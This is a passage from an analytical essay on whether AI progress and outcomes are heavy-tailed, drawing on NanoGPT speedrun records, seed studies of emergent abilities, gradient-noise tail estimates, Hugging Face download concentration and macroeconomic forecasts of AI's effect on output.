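| 42–77 | 2.35 to 1.43 | 36 | 0.014 | 73 |

The third row starts above the end of the second because the organisers changed the timing rules and updated the software, then timed record 21 again. That added 2.7% to its time, and 18 of the next 20 records each improved the time by less than that. According to the repository, records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, narrowly missed the target loss. The organisers kept them because they thought one of their own changes had caused the misses.

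A forecaster in November 2024 who knew that 32 more records were coming, and assumed that each would bring the average log-gain so far, would have predicted a time of about half a second for record 41. The actual time was 2 minutes 21 seconds. A power-law decline like that of Erdil and Sevilla, fitted to the same eight gains, does better but still gives 24 seconds. A forecaster who averaged the gains from records 22 to 41 and applied that average to the next 36 records would have predicted 1.49 minutes for record 77, close to the actual 1.43. The average failed when the typical gain was shrinking and worked once it had steadied, and the variance had nothing to do with either result.

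Pooling all 40 gains up to record 41 mixes large early gains with small later ones, which makes the data look heavier-tailed than they are. The pooled standard deviation is 0.103, above the mean of 0.075. The first 20 gains and the last 20 each have a standard deviation below their own mean.

The Hill estimator gives the 40 log-gains a tail index of 2.6 when computed from the four largest values, 1.3 from the five largest and 1.1 from the six largest. The first estimate implies that log-gains have finite variance, and the other two imply infinite variance.

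Extrapolating the decline would also have given a wrong forecast. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, when gains resumed. A commenter on the post had thought the contest was saturated. The post lists 16 separate changes from those three months, with rough estimates of the time each saved. The estimates range from 0.5 to 4 seconds, with a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 1.15. This list is closer than the official one to a sample of single ideas, and it has no extreme values.

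Progress has continued since. *TrainBridge* (2026), a paper on adapting training code to other chips, lists 128 seconds for record 50. In June, Wang (2026) reported a cut from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a gain of about 3%, which is twice the recent average.

The contest has a second track, for a model nearly three times the size. The baseline took 5.8 hours, and the next record, in January 2025, took 29.3 minutes. The six records after that together brought the time down to 24.5 minutes. Measured in logarithms, the first improvement accounts for 93% of all the progress on the list. It was so large because the organiser had scaled up the code from the smaller track, so it combined some twenty records' worth of ordinary gains that nobody had yet applied to the larger model. Without knowing this, a reader of the list would suspect a very heavy tail.

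New contests often start with large gains for a similar reason. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a contest to train a model for tabular data, in which the time fell by a factor of 81, from 74.32 minutes to 0.92. The gains per record were much larger than in the NanoGPT contest.

### Deep ideas and big gains

In April 2026 METR published a classification of the first 77 NanoGPT records, which were set by 36 contributors. With help from an AI coding tool, one of its researchers sorted the records by how non-obvious the idea was, from shallow (tuning a setting, updating a library) through moderate and deep to breakthrough. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deep ideas and breakthroughs together made it about 1.5 times faster, for a total speedup of 31 times. When the records are grouped by origin instead, ideas taken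 directly from existing papers or software account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6.

The sorting is one person's judgement, but individual records support it. The contest's clearest breakthrough was Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights during training. It cut the record time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26-fold speed-up, and developers later used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Record 12 gave a larger speed-up, 1.43-fold, mostly by switching to a newly released software library. The size of a record's gain is therefore a poor guide to how much the idea behind it matters elsewhere.

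METR found four records that contestants had credited partly to AI systems, and rated all four shallow to moderate. *Aster* (2026), which describes one of these systems, gives gains of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three of them. These gains are about the size of other recent ones. METR warns that four cases are too few to show whether AI contributions are shallower than human ones. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded these records.

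Hans Gundlach, an economist of AI progress, and Parker Whitfill have each compared the contest's current code with the original 2019 training of GPT-2, the OpenAI model it imitates. According to METR, both found that the number of arithmetic operations needed for training fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Their estimates of the total gain differ far more, with Whitfill estimating a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware and Gundlach a reduction in cost of about 75-fold.

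A larger problem is that the size of a gain can depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested algorithmic innovations by experiment. Most gave small improvements that were about the same at every scale and together came to less than a factor of ten, roughly 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of computing power. The biggest gains came from innovations whose benefit grows with scale, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

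The speed-up from an idea of this kind depends on the scale of training. Suppose that it makes training 5% faster at the scale of the NanoGPT contest, and that the speed-up factor grows by 30% with every tenfold increase in computing power. With a million times more computing power, the same idea makes training about five times faster. Because a minor gain in the contest could be a large one at the frontier, NanoGPT's thin tail may understate how heavy the tail is at the scale where companies work.

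*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were increasing their computing power and looked for methods that suited it. If so, researchers limited to a fixed amount of computing power would look for different ideas and might find larger gains than the historical record suggests.

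### Jumps in older technologies

Lists of AI records are short, so some researchers have looked for jumps in other technologies. The most thorough survey is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it arrived. If a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and was rising by 2 a year, a new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. In the survey, a discontinuity counts as large if it is at least 100 years, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be well outside it.

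AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, or jumps more than ten years ahead of trend, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities, and these accounted for 14% of the progress. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound because it picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It found no discontinuities in its two AI trends, which covered chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the 2012 system that started the deep-learning boom.

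The 1.4% is close to Erdil and Sevilla's one in fifty, but the agreement means little, because their figure counts gains ten times the typical size, while the 1.4% counts gains worth a century of progress. Measuring gains in years can also produce extreme values simply because it divides by the previous rate of progress, which may be close to zero. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the tallest structures took about 7,000 years to rise from 5 to 13 metres. Against such a slow trend, almost any tall building is centuries early, and the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, is a large discontinuity. A ratio whose denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero often has no finite mean, so these figures are a poor basis for estimating a tail index.

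How early a record appears also depends on the trend line. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Ship sizes were growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years early against a hyperbolic curve. Against a linear or exponential trend, it would be about 400 years early.

Some jumps began a faster trend. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987 put it 140 years ahead of that trend. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

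Other jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold, like the jump on the second NanoGPT track. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly the whole distance. When they first did so in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as ships. The first intercontinental missile crossed the same kind of threshold in 1957, and Grace argues that a forecaster could have predicted that jump by following the speed and range of rockets instead of the record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic.

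## Repeated training runs: how much outcomes vary by chance

Unlike the history of rocketry, the training of a small language model can be repeated hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, to see whether jumps in performance happen again. These experiments bear on a long-running dispute about whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly as they get bigger.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

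Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report results for a well-known case, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

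Extrapolation also failed on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one example, and its developers suggested its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, later did better than chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness comes from the scoring. In a hand-compiled list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability.

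A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% | 8 |
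| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 0.4 |

Accuracy per token rises steadily, but on 20-token answers the model appears to have no ability until that accuracy reaches about 80%, and then appears to gain it quickly. A model with 70% accuracy per token would get about one question right, or none, on a 1,000-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, the scores improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. If this explanation is right, the jump involves no randomness, and a forecaster who tracks accuracy per token can calculate when the exact-match score will rise sharply.

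Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can hide steady gains, but they thought this was at best part of the explanation for sudden jumps. Later tests support them on some tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on the similar C-Eval. Scores began to improve sharply once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when the score was the probability the model gave to the right answer, which is a continuous measure. Berti and colleagues add that counting wrong tokens is a poor test of arithmetic, because answering 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

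Their survey also describes contrary evidence from Sun and Wang (2025), who found no sudden transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. This is weak evidence against jumps in single models, because an average over thousands of different models would be smooth even if each one acquired the ability abruptly, as long as they did so at different sizes.

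### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Researchers usually train only one or a few models of each size. Zhao and colleagues argue that near a jump, repeated runs fall into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures, and that a curve drawn from single runs jumps when it passes from one cluster to the other.

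Researchers trained small models from scratch, with 200 random seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on problems of length up to 35 and tested on problems of length 40. The counting models were trained on sequences of length up to 30 and tested on producing sequences of length 60.

At the smallest sizes, every addition run failed on the longer problems. At larger sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs failing almost completely and others doing well. The most common score jumped abruptly at a certain size. But the share of runs that scored above 20%, and the average score of those runs, rose gradually except for a sharp increase from two layers to three. That increase seems to mark the minimum size at which a model can learn the task, which is smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded.

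On the counting task, seed 93 gave a sudden jump across model sizes and seed 205 gave something close to a straight line, so a researcher who followed only one seed could have reported either a jump or steady progress. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a laboratory trains one model of each size. It would have a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, which could come at any of the four steps, and a 41% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

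Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact match with a continuous score based on the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The two clusters remained, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

Training hundreds of large models would have cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers started from a finished one, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5. They replaced the values in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained 80 such copies on each of several mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero, well below the 25% that guessing would give, because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or more.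 Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. A version of the model three times as large consistently reached that level when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the mixture.

The clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the nearest distribution with a single peak, rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 copies had one smooth, nearly symmetric peak.

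The Qwen results are less direct evidence than the addition results. All the copies share the lower layers of one trained model, so they are not independent training runs, and they differ mainly in whether they learned the answer format.

Outcomes split more sharply in a grammar experiment that trained models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a shortcut, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. They were then tested on sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Most three-layer models scored about 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

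### When an ability appears during training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when each training run acquires an ability. They used Pythia, a family of public models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and copies saved throughout training. In the main task, the model sees a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, which it has to supply. They counted the ability as present if the right number was the model's top choice at the end of training, then searched the saved copies for the point where the ability first appeared.

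At the smaller sizes, some runs never acquired the ability, and the others acquired it at very different points in training. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs succeeded, and larger models generally succeeded earlier. Ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%.

The study also identifies a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Just before the model could do the repetition task, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. In the next saved copy, one head concentrated on the previous token and another on the matching place in the first sequence. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of the most influential heads, up to 16 of them, from the later copy and inserted them into the earlier one. This gave the earlier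 copy most of the performance it lacked.

One study tested how models find the right attention pattern, using artificial tasks where that pattern was known. Models learned easily when inputs were short, but made no progress in 10,000 steps when inputs were long enough. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right pattern, the models learned almost at once. The researchers suspect that each head searches separately, so more heads give a model more chances to find the pattern. If so, the probability of success would rise smoothly with model size, even though each success is sudden.

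The experiments test only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the main results use a single prompt per task. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so scores on a benchmark with thousands of questions would improve more smoothly than performance on any single question.

The same fifty Pythia runs look much more uniform on ordinary benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size on any of four tests. It found only two, both with 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in training loss. Normally distributed scores would also put a few of the fifty runs outside that range, so the count gives no sign of a heavy tail. Runs with nearly the same average score can still differ a good deal in which questions they get right. Agreement between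 runs on individual questions was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### A finite variance and an average that describes no run

Benchmark scores have a ceiling, so their variance is finite, as it is for gains on a score out of 100. If X is a score between 0 and 1 and m is its mean, then X² is never larger than X, so

variance = E[X²] − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m) ≤ 0.25.

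The variance of a score between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, which it reaches only when half of the runs score 0 and half score 1. The average of n independent runs therefore has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n, so 25 runs are enough to bring it to 0.1 or less.

In that extreme case the mean is 0.5, so a forecast of the mean would miss every run by half the scale. A forecaster who checked only whether the variance was finite would not notice this problem. By contrast, the symmetric heavy-tailed distribution in the first section has infinite variance, but its mean describes the middle of the distribution well.

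Replacing the mean with the median, a common remedy for heavy tails, does not help. Suppose that successful runs score 0.9 and failed ones 0.02. If a slightly bigger model raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, the mean rises from 0.42 to 0.50, but the median rises from 0.02 to 0.9. The exceedance probability, here the chance of scoring above 0.5, rises only from 45% to 55%. It is the most useful of the three numbers, and forecasters can report it alongside the typical score of a successful run. But estimating it takes many runs. When the true chance is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 seeds and 3.5 with 200.

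The mean can also mislead about the direction of progress. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell and then rose again as they made the models wider. The average score of successful runs rose throughout, and the dip came entirely from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

The 0.25 bound applies to scores, but not to the time a run takes to acquire an ability. If every run had the same small chance of finding the right attention pattern at each step, the waiting times would be roughly exponential, with a finite variance. If the chance differs between seeds, the tail is heavier. If the chances follow a gamma distribution, for example, the waiting times have a power-law tail, and their variance or even their mean can be infinite. Ten runs per size, all stopped at the same step, are too few to show which of these distributions the waiting times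 follow.

### Heavy-tailed noise in single training steps

Some researchers claim that training involves infinite variance, but in single steps, not final results. At each step, the computer estimates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next change to the model's weights, from a small batch of examples. Gradient noise is the difference between this estimate and the gradient for the whole training set. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that this noise follows a stable distribution with α below 2. They measured it in image classifiers trained on three small data sets and reported that larger batches barely brought it closer to a normal distribution.

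Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues got a different result in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2019). They sampled the noise from 1,000 batches at a time, projected it onto 1,000 random directions and applied two standard tests of normality. In one image network, the noise looked normal throughout training with 4,096 examples per batch, only early in training with 256, and never with 32. This change with batch size counts against a stable distribution, because averages of stable draws keep the same shape, as changes in cotton prices seemed to in Mandelbrot's data.

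Panigrahi and colleagues also found two errors in how the 2019 paper estimated α. The method is reliable only for data that follow a stable distribution, like the stable fits DuMouchel criticised, and it treats the noise in different weights as independent. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) also makes the first objection.

*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Gradients usually have a power-law tail across different weights at the same step, but are close to normally distributed for a single weight across batches. The heavy tail would then mostly reflect lasting differences between weights, not the random choice of batch.

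Researchers still report heavy-tailed noise in language models. *Open Problem* (2026) calls it ubiquitous. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found it while fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found it while pretraining a small language model, where the noise grew in proportion to the gradient. The pretraining paper estimated the tail index with Şimşekli and colleagues' method, so the objections to that method also apply to this estimate. A heavy tail also does not imply infinite variance. In a related case, *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) fitted two distributions to the weights that training produces. The stable distribution greatly overestimated the tails, while Student's t-distribution,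 which can have a finite variance, fitted much better.

Final results could have finite variance even if the noise in single training steps had infinite variance. A final score between 0 and 1 always has finite variance. Many training methods also limit how much one extreme gradient can move the weights, for example by using only the sign of each gradient entry. Zhao and colleagues measured the training loss across 80 seeds and found one narrow range of outcomes with no long tail.

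### Seed studies on larger models

Companies almost never train a frontier model twice with only the seed changed, because each run costs too much. Cost also limits repeated runs in academic work on much smaller models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most of its experiments. For one model with 3 billion parameters, it reports three runs with different seeds, which had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

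Other studies found more variation. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even with the data order fixed, but loss on Wikipedia text and scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, were fairly stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning project, found that scores varied between seeds by about twice the test's sampling error of 3.4 percentage points.

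The most thorough study of a larger model is *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* by Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024). They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 210 billion tokens, in the same order, and changed only the starting weights. The table shows some of the results in percentage points, with standard deviations averaged over the whole of training.

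| Benchmark | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds | Sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1 | 0.2 | ±0.9 |
| COPA (100 questions) | 78.8 | 2.2 | ±8.3 |
| HumanEval (164 programming problems) | 11.9 | 1.1 | ±4.0 |
| MATH | 1.5 | 0.2 | ±0.3 |
| MMLU | 25.9 | 0.6 | ±0.7 |

These runs had very similar results, with no sign of a heavy tail. But they provide little evidence about emergent abilities, because all ten models still scored near the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. Madaan and colleagues also trained a model with 13 billion parameters for longer. Its MMLU score jumped at about 800 billion tokens, whether measured by accuracy or by a continuous metric. They trained only one such model, so nobody knows whether a second would have jumped at the same point or much later.

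Frontier models may acquire a given ability more reliably than smaller models, since the chance of acquiring one generally rose with size in both seed experiments on emergent abilities. But forecasters mostly ask about abilities that only the newest models have, or that no model has yet, and those are the abilities most likely to appear in some training runs but not others. A company that trains one model and finds a new ability can't tell from that run whether the chance of acquiring it was 30% or 90%.

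## Economic returns to AI models and firms

Among AI outcomes, economic ones most resemble film revenue, but they include three separate quantities: the earnings of a single product or firm, AI's contribution to a whole economy's output, and the cost of AI failures. A heavy tail in one does not imply a heavy tail in the others.

### What inventions and start-ups earn

AI products have a short commercial history, so the best long-run evidence comes from older technologies. In *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) assembled data on patents, university licences, venture-backed start-ups and new drugs. They ranked the rewards in each dataset, plotted rank against value on logarithmic axes, and fitted a line to roughly the most valuable quarter. The slope of that line gives the tail index.

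As a check on their result, the last column of the table shows the tail index that the Hill estimator would give for a very large sample from a log-normal with the same share of value in its top tenth, cut at the same point.

| Data set | Outcomes | Share of value in top tenth | Outcomes in the tail | Fitted α | α a log-normal would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 81 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
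| German patents on US inventions | 222 | 81–85% | 63 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 30 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Six universities' licences, 1991 | 350 | 93% | 153 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Start-ups (Venture Economics) | 383 | 62% | 136 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Start-ups (Horsley Keogh) | 670 | 59% | 285 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Drugs launched in the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 23 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Drugs launched 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 17 | 1.36 | 1.35 |

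Taken literally, the first six indices imply an infinite mean, and the two for drugs imply a finite mean with infinite variance. But a log-normal, whose mean and variance are finite, would produce nearly the same numbers in six of the eight cases. Part of that agreement is automatic, because Scherer and colleagues assumed a log-normal to estimate the top-tenth share wherever they had only ranges of values. They concluded that a log-normal usually fits best, since the plotted points bend away from a straight line. Scherer had reached the same conclusion about royalties, drugs and start-ups in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (1996).

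However, Silverberg and Verspagen (2007) found tail indices below 1, which imply an infinite mean, for some innovations. Chen and Wang (2024) include this result in their review of such cases in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. In the table, the patents on US inventions are the best candidate for a tail heavier than log-normal.

The difference between the two readings matters less to an investor than it seems to. If start-up returns have α below 1, the average return never stabilizes as the portfolio grows. If they follow the log-normal that matches the Venture Economics data, bringing the standard error of the average down to 10% of the mean takes about 1,100 independent investments, which few venture funds could make. For the German patents it takes about 42,000, more comparable patents than any company could own.

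The tail index of a group of firms also changes as the firms age. Scherer and colleagues followed high-technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986, and tracked the value of a $1,000 investment in each. For the top 13 survivors, the fitted index was 1.25 at the end of 1987, 0.95 in 1991 and 0.72 in 1995. Monthly prices moved much like a random walk. When a firm's value is multiplied by a random factor every month, the distribution of values approaches a log-normal that keeps widening, so the index fitted to its tail keeps falling. A forecaster who estimated the tail from two-year-old AI companies would therefore probably underestimate how heavy it will be when the same companies are ten years old.

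This result bears on De Vany and Walls's theory that a film's success leads to further success. Scherer and colleagues tested for this feedback by checking whether companies' early price trends continued. Only six of 53 companies showed a persistent rising trend, most clearly Microsoft, whose operating system locked customers in. Ordinary random growth can produce very unequal outcomes without this feedback.

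Microsoft, which the original search missed, also shows how much the total return can depend on one company. The $110,000 invested in the 110 companies in the sample grew to $534,580 by the end of 1995. Another $1,000 invested in Microsoft would have grown to $129,958, raising the total by 24%.

Technical risk is not the main source of the inequality either. Earlier research on 16 corporations estimated that a research project had a 57% chance of meeting its technical goals, then a 65% chance of being brought to market, and then a 74% chance of making an adequate return. Scherer and colleagues simulated 156 firms with success rates scattered around those figures and the same potential profit for each. The top tenth of firms took only 24% of the profit, and the tail index was 4.33. They had to assume markets of very unequal size to reproduce the real data. For AI, this suggests that the uncertain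 training outcomes described in the previous section would do less to create a long tail of returns than differences in how many people want the product.

### Usage and downloads of AI models

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can run, has the largest count of what people do with AI models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. About 0.3% of the models (2,875) accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

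As a rough calculation, if downloads followed a Pareto distribution, that share would imply an α of at most about 1.14, and so a finite mean and infinite variance. If they followed a log-normal distribution, the same share would put the mean at about 38 times the median, and the variance would be finite. Longpre and colleagues measured concentration but did not fit either distribution.

Concentration also changed over the period, so it is doubtful that a single index fits all years. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty then rose from 20% to over 50%, as hobbyists adapted image generators. In 2025 concentration began to rise again, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14% of the latest year's downloads.

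*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) fits a power law to the use of 874 adapters, which are small add-ons that change the style or subject of an image generator. The top 5% accounted for 53.5% of use. A goodness-of-fit test rejected a power law for the full set (p = 0.003) but not for the 154 most used adapters (p = 0.40). The fitted exponent for those 154 was 2.04. If it describes the probability density, as is usual with this method, the tail index is 1.04, with a standard error of about 0.08. That is far below 2, the threshold under which variance is infinite, though a log-normal, which has finite variance, might fit just as well.

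Model downloads are free, and Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models, which companies sell without releasing them, account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Revenue is therefore probably more concentrated than downloads, but there are too few large sellers to measure the tail reliably. With three firms above the threshold, the standard error of the Hill estimate of the tail index is 58% of the estimate. An estimated index of 1.2 would have a two-standard-error range from below zero to 2.6, which is too wide to be informative. Pooling AI companies with other software firms would add observations, but it requires assuming that both groups have the same tail.

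### When shocks to single firms do not average out

An economist who knows the actual sizes of the leading firms can do without the tail index. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, worked out how much the fortunes of individual firms move a whole economy. Suppose each firm's output changes by a random percentage every year, with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. Then the standard deviation of total growth is σ·h, where

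h = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

and sᵢ is firm i's share of total output. With a million equal firms, h is one in a thousand. Gabaix puts σ at 12% for large American firms, so total output would vary by only 0.012% a year, against real fluctuations of around 1%. This is why economists had usually looked for causes that hit every firm at once.

If firm sizes have a power-law tail with α between 1 and 2, the size of the largest of N firms grows like N^(1/α), while the total grows like N. The largest firm's share and the volatility of the total both shrink only like N^(−(1 − 1/α)). A sample mean converges at the same slow rate when the variance is infinite. With ten times as many firms, volatility falls by 68% if the variance of firm sizes is finite, 54% if α is 1.5, and 25% if α is 1.14.

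The sizes of American firms have an estimated index of 1.059, close to the lower limit. For the United States in 2008, Gabaix calculated h directly from sales and got 5.3%. Multiplying by 12% gives 0.6%. Firms also hire and invest more when productivity rises. Gabaix estimates that this multiplies the effect by 2.6, giving 1.7%. The average h across all countries is 22%, which gives 6.8%. Gabaix also measured how far each of the top 100 American firms departed from the average growth of large firms, and found that these departures accounted for about a third of the variation in GDP growth. This test is less secure than the arithmetic, since a shock that affects big firms more than small ones would look the same in the data. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) extended the argument to trade and found that large firms help explain why small and open countries have more volatile economies.

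None of this requires infinite variance. Gabaix notes that the numbers would hardly change if firm sizes were log-normal with a large enough spread, because they depend on h, which anyone can compute from the sales figures.

We can do the same for AI. In the year to August 2025, the ten most downloaded developers on Hugging Face had shares ranging from 16.4% down to 2.2%. Those ten alone give h = 0.215, the same as about 22 developers of equal size, regardless of how many thousands of smaller ones there are. Gabaix cites 40% a year as the volatility of firm size among listed American companies. If AI developers are that volatile, chance events at individual developers would move total downloads by almost 9% a year.

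Paid AI is probably more concentrated. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies have 40%, 25% and 15% of the revenue and twenty others have 1% each. Then h is 0.50, and at 40% volatility, company-level shocks make the sector's revenue vary by 20% a year. Replacing the twenty small companies with 2,000 tiny ones with the same combined share would leave that variation at about 20%. If the sector's output were 5% of GDP, these shocks would move GDP by about one percentage point a year, as much as the fluctuations that Gabaix set out to explain.

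Shocks to AI companies are not independent, and this affects the estimate in two opposite ways. The companies share methods, chips and customers, and a shock that hits all of them does not average out. When a customer leaves one AI company for another, however, the sector's total stays the same. Gabaix found that growth rates among the top 100 American firms were almost uncorrelated, but those firms mostly sell different things, whereas the leading AI companies sell much the same thing.

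Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2017) show in *Microeconomic Origins of Macroeconomic Tail Risks* that if some firms are far more important as suppliers than others, an economy with thin-tailed shocks can suffer deep recessions as often as one with heavy-tailed shocks. A chip maker that supplies every large AI developer would be such a supplier.

### Forecasts of AI's effect on output

Economists disagree by a factor of ten or more about how much AI will add to output or productivity over a decade. Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output obtained from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Goldman Sachs economists forecast in 2023 that generative AI would raise world GDP by 7% over a similar period. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and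 1.24 percentage points to productivity growth each year, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years, that range runs from under 1% to about 13%.

The calculations behind these forecasts cannot produce a heavy tail, despite the wide spread in their results. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will perform profitably within ten years (4.6%) by the average cost saving on those tasks (14.4%), which gives 0.66%. Both factors must lie between 0 and 1, so their product has a finite variance whatever probabilities a forecaster assigns to them. Aghion and Bunel used the same framework with different readings of the evidence, and their highest estimate is about eighteen times their lowest. The forecasters disagree about how many tasks AI can do, how many firms will find it worth using, and how much it saves.

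Research can settle such questions, which is good news for forecasters. A survey of adoption or a trial of cost savings narrows the range directly, whereas more data do little to improve an estimate of the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. The inputs are also dated, because all three forecasts rely on evidence about AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and the share of tasks that AI can do has grown since.

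The formula is also an approximation for small changes. It assumes a fixed list of tasks and leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research. Forecasts of growth at tens of percent a year come from models that include this effect, which can itself produce a heavy tail or even an infinite expected value.

### What failures cost

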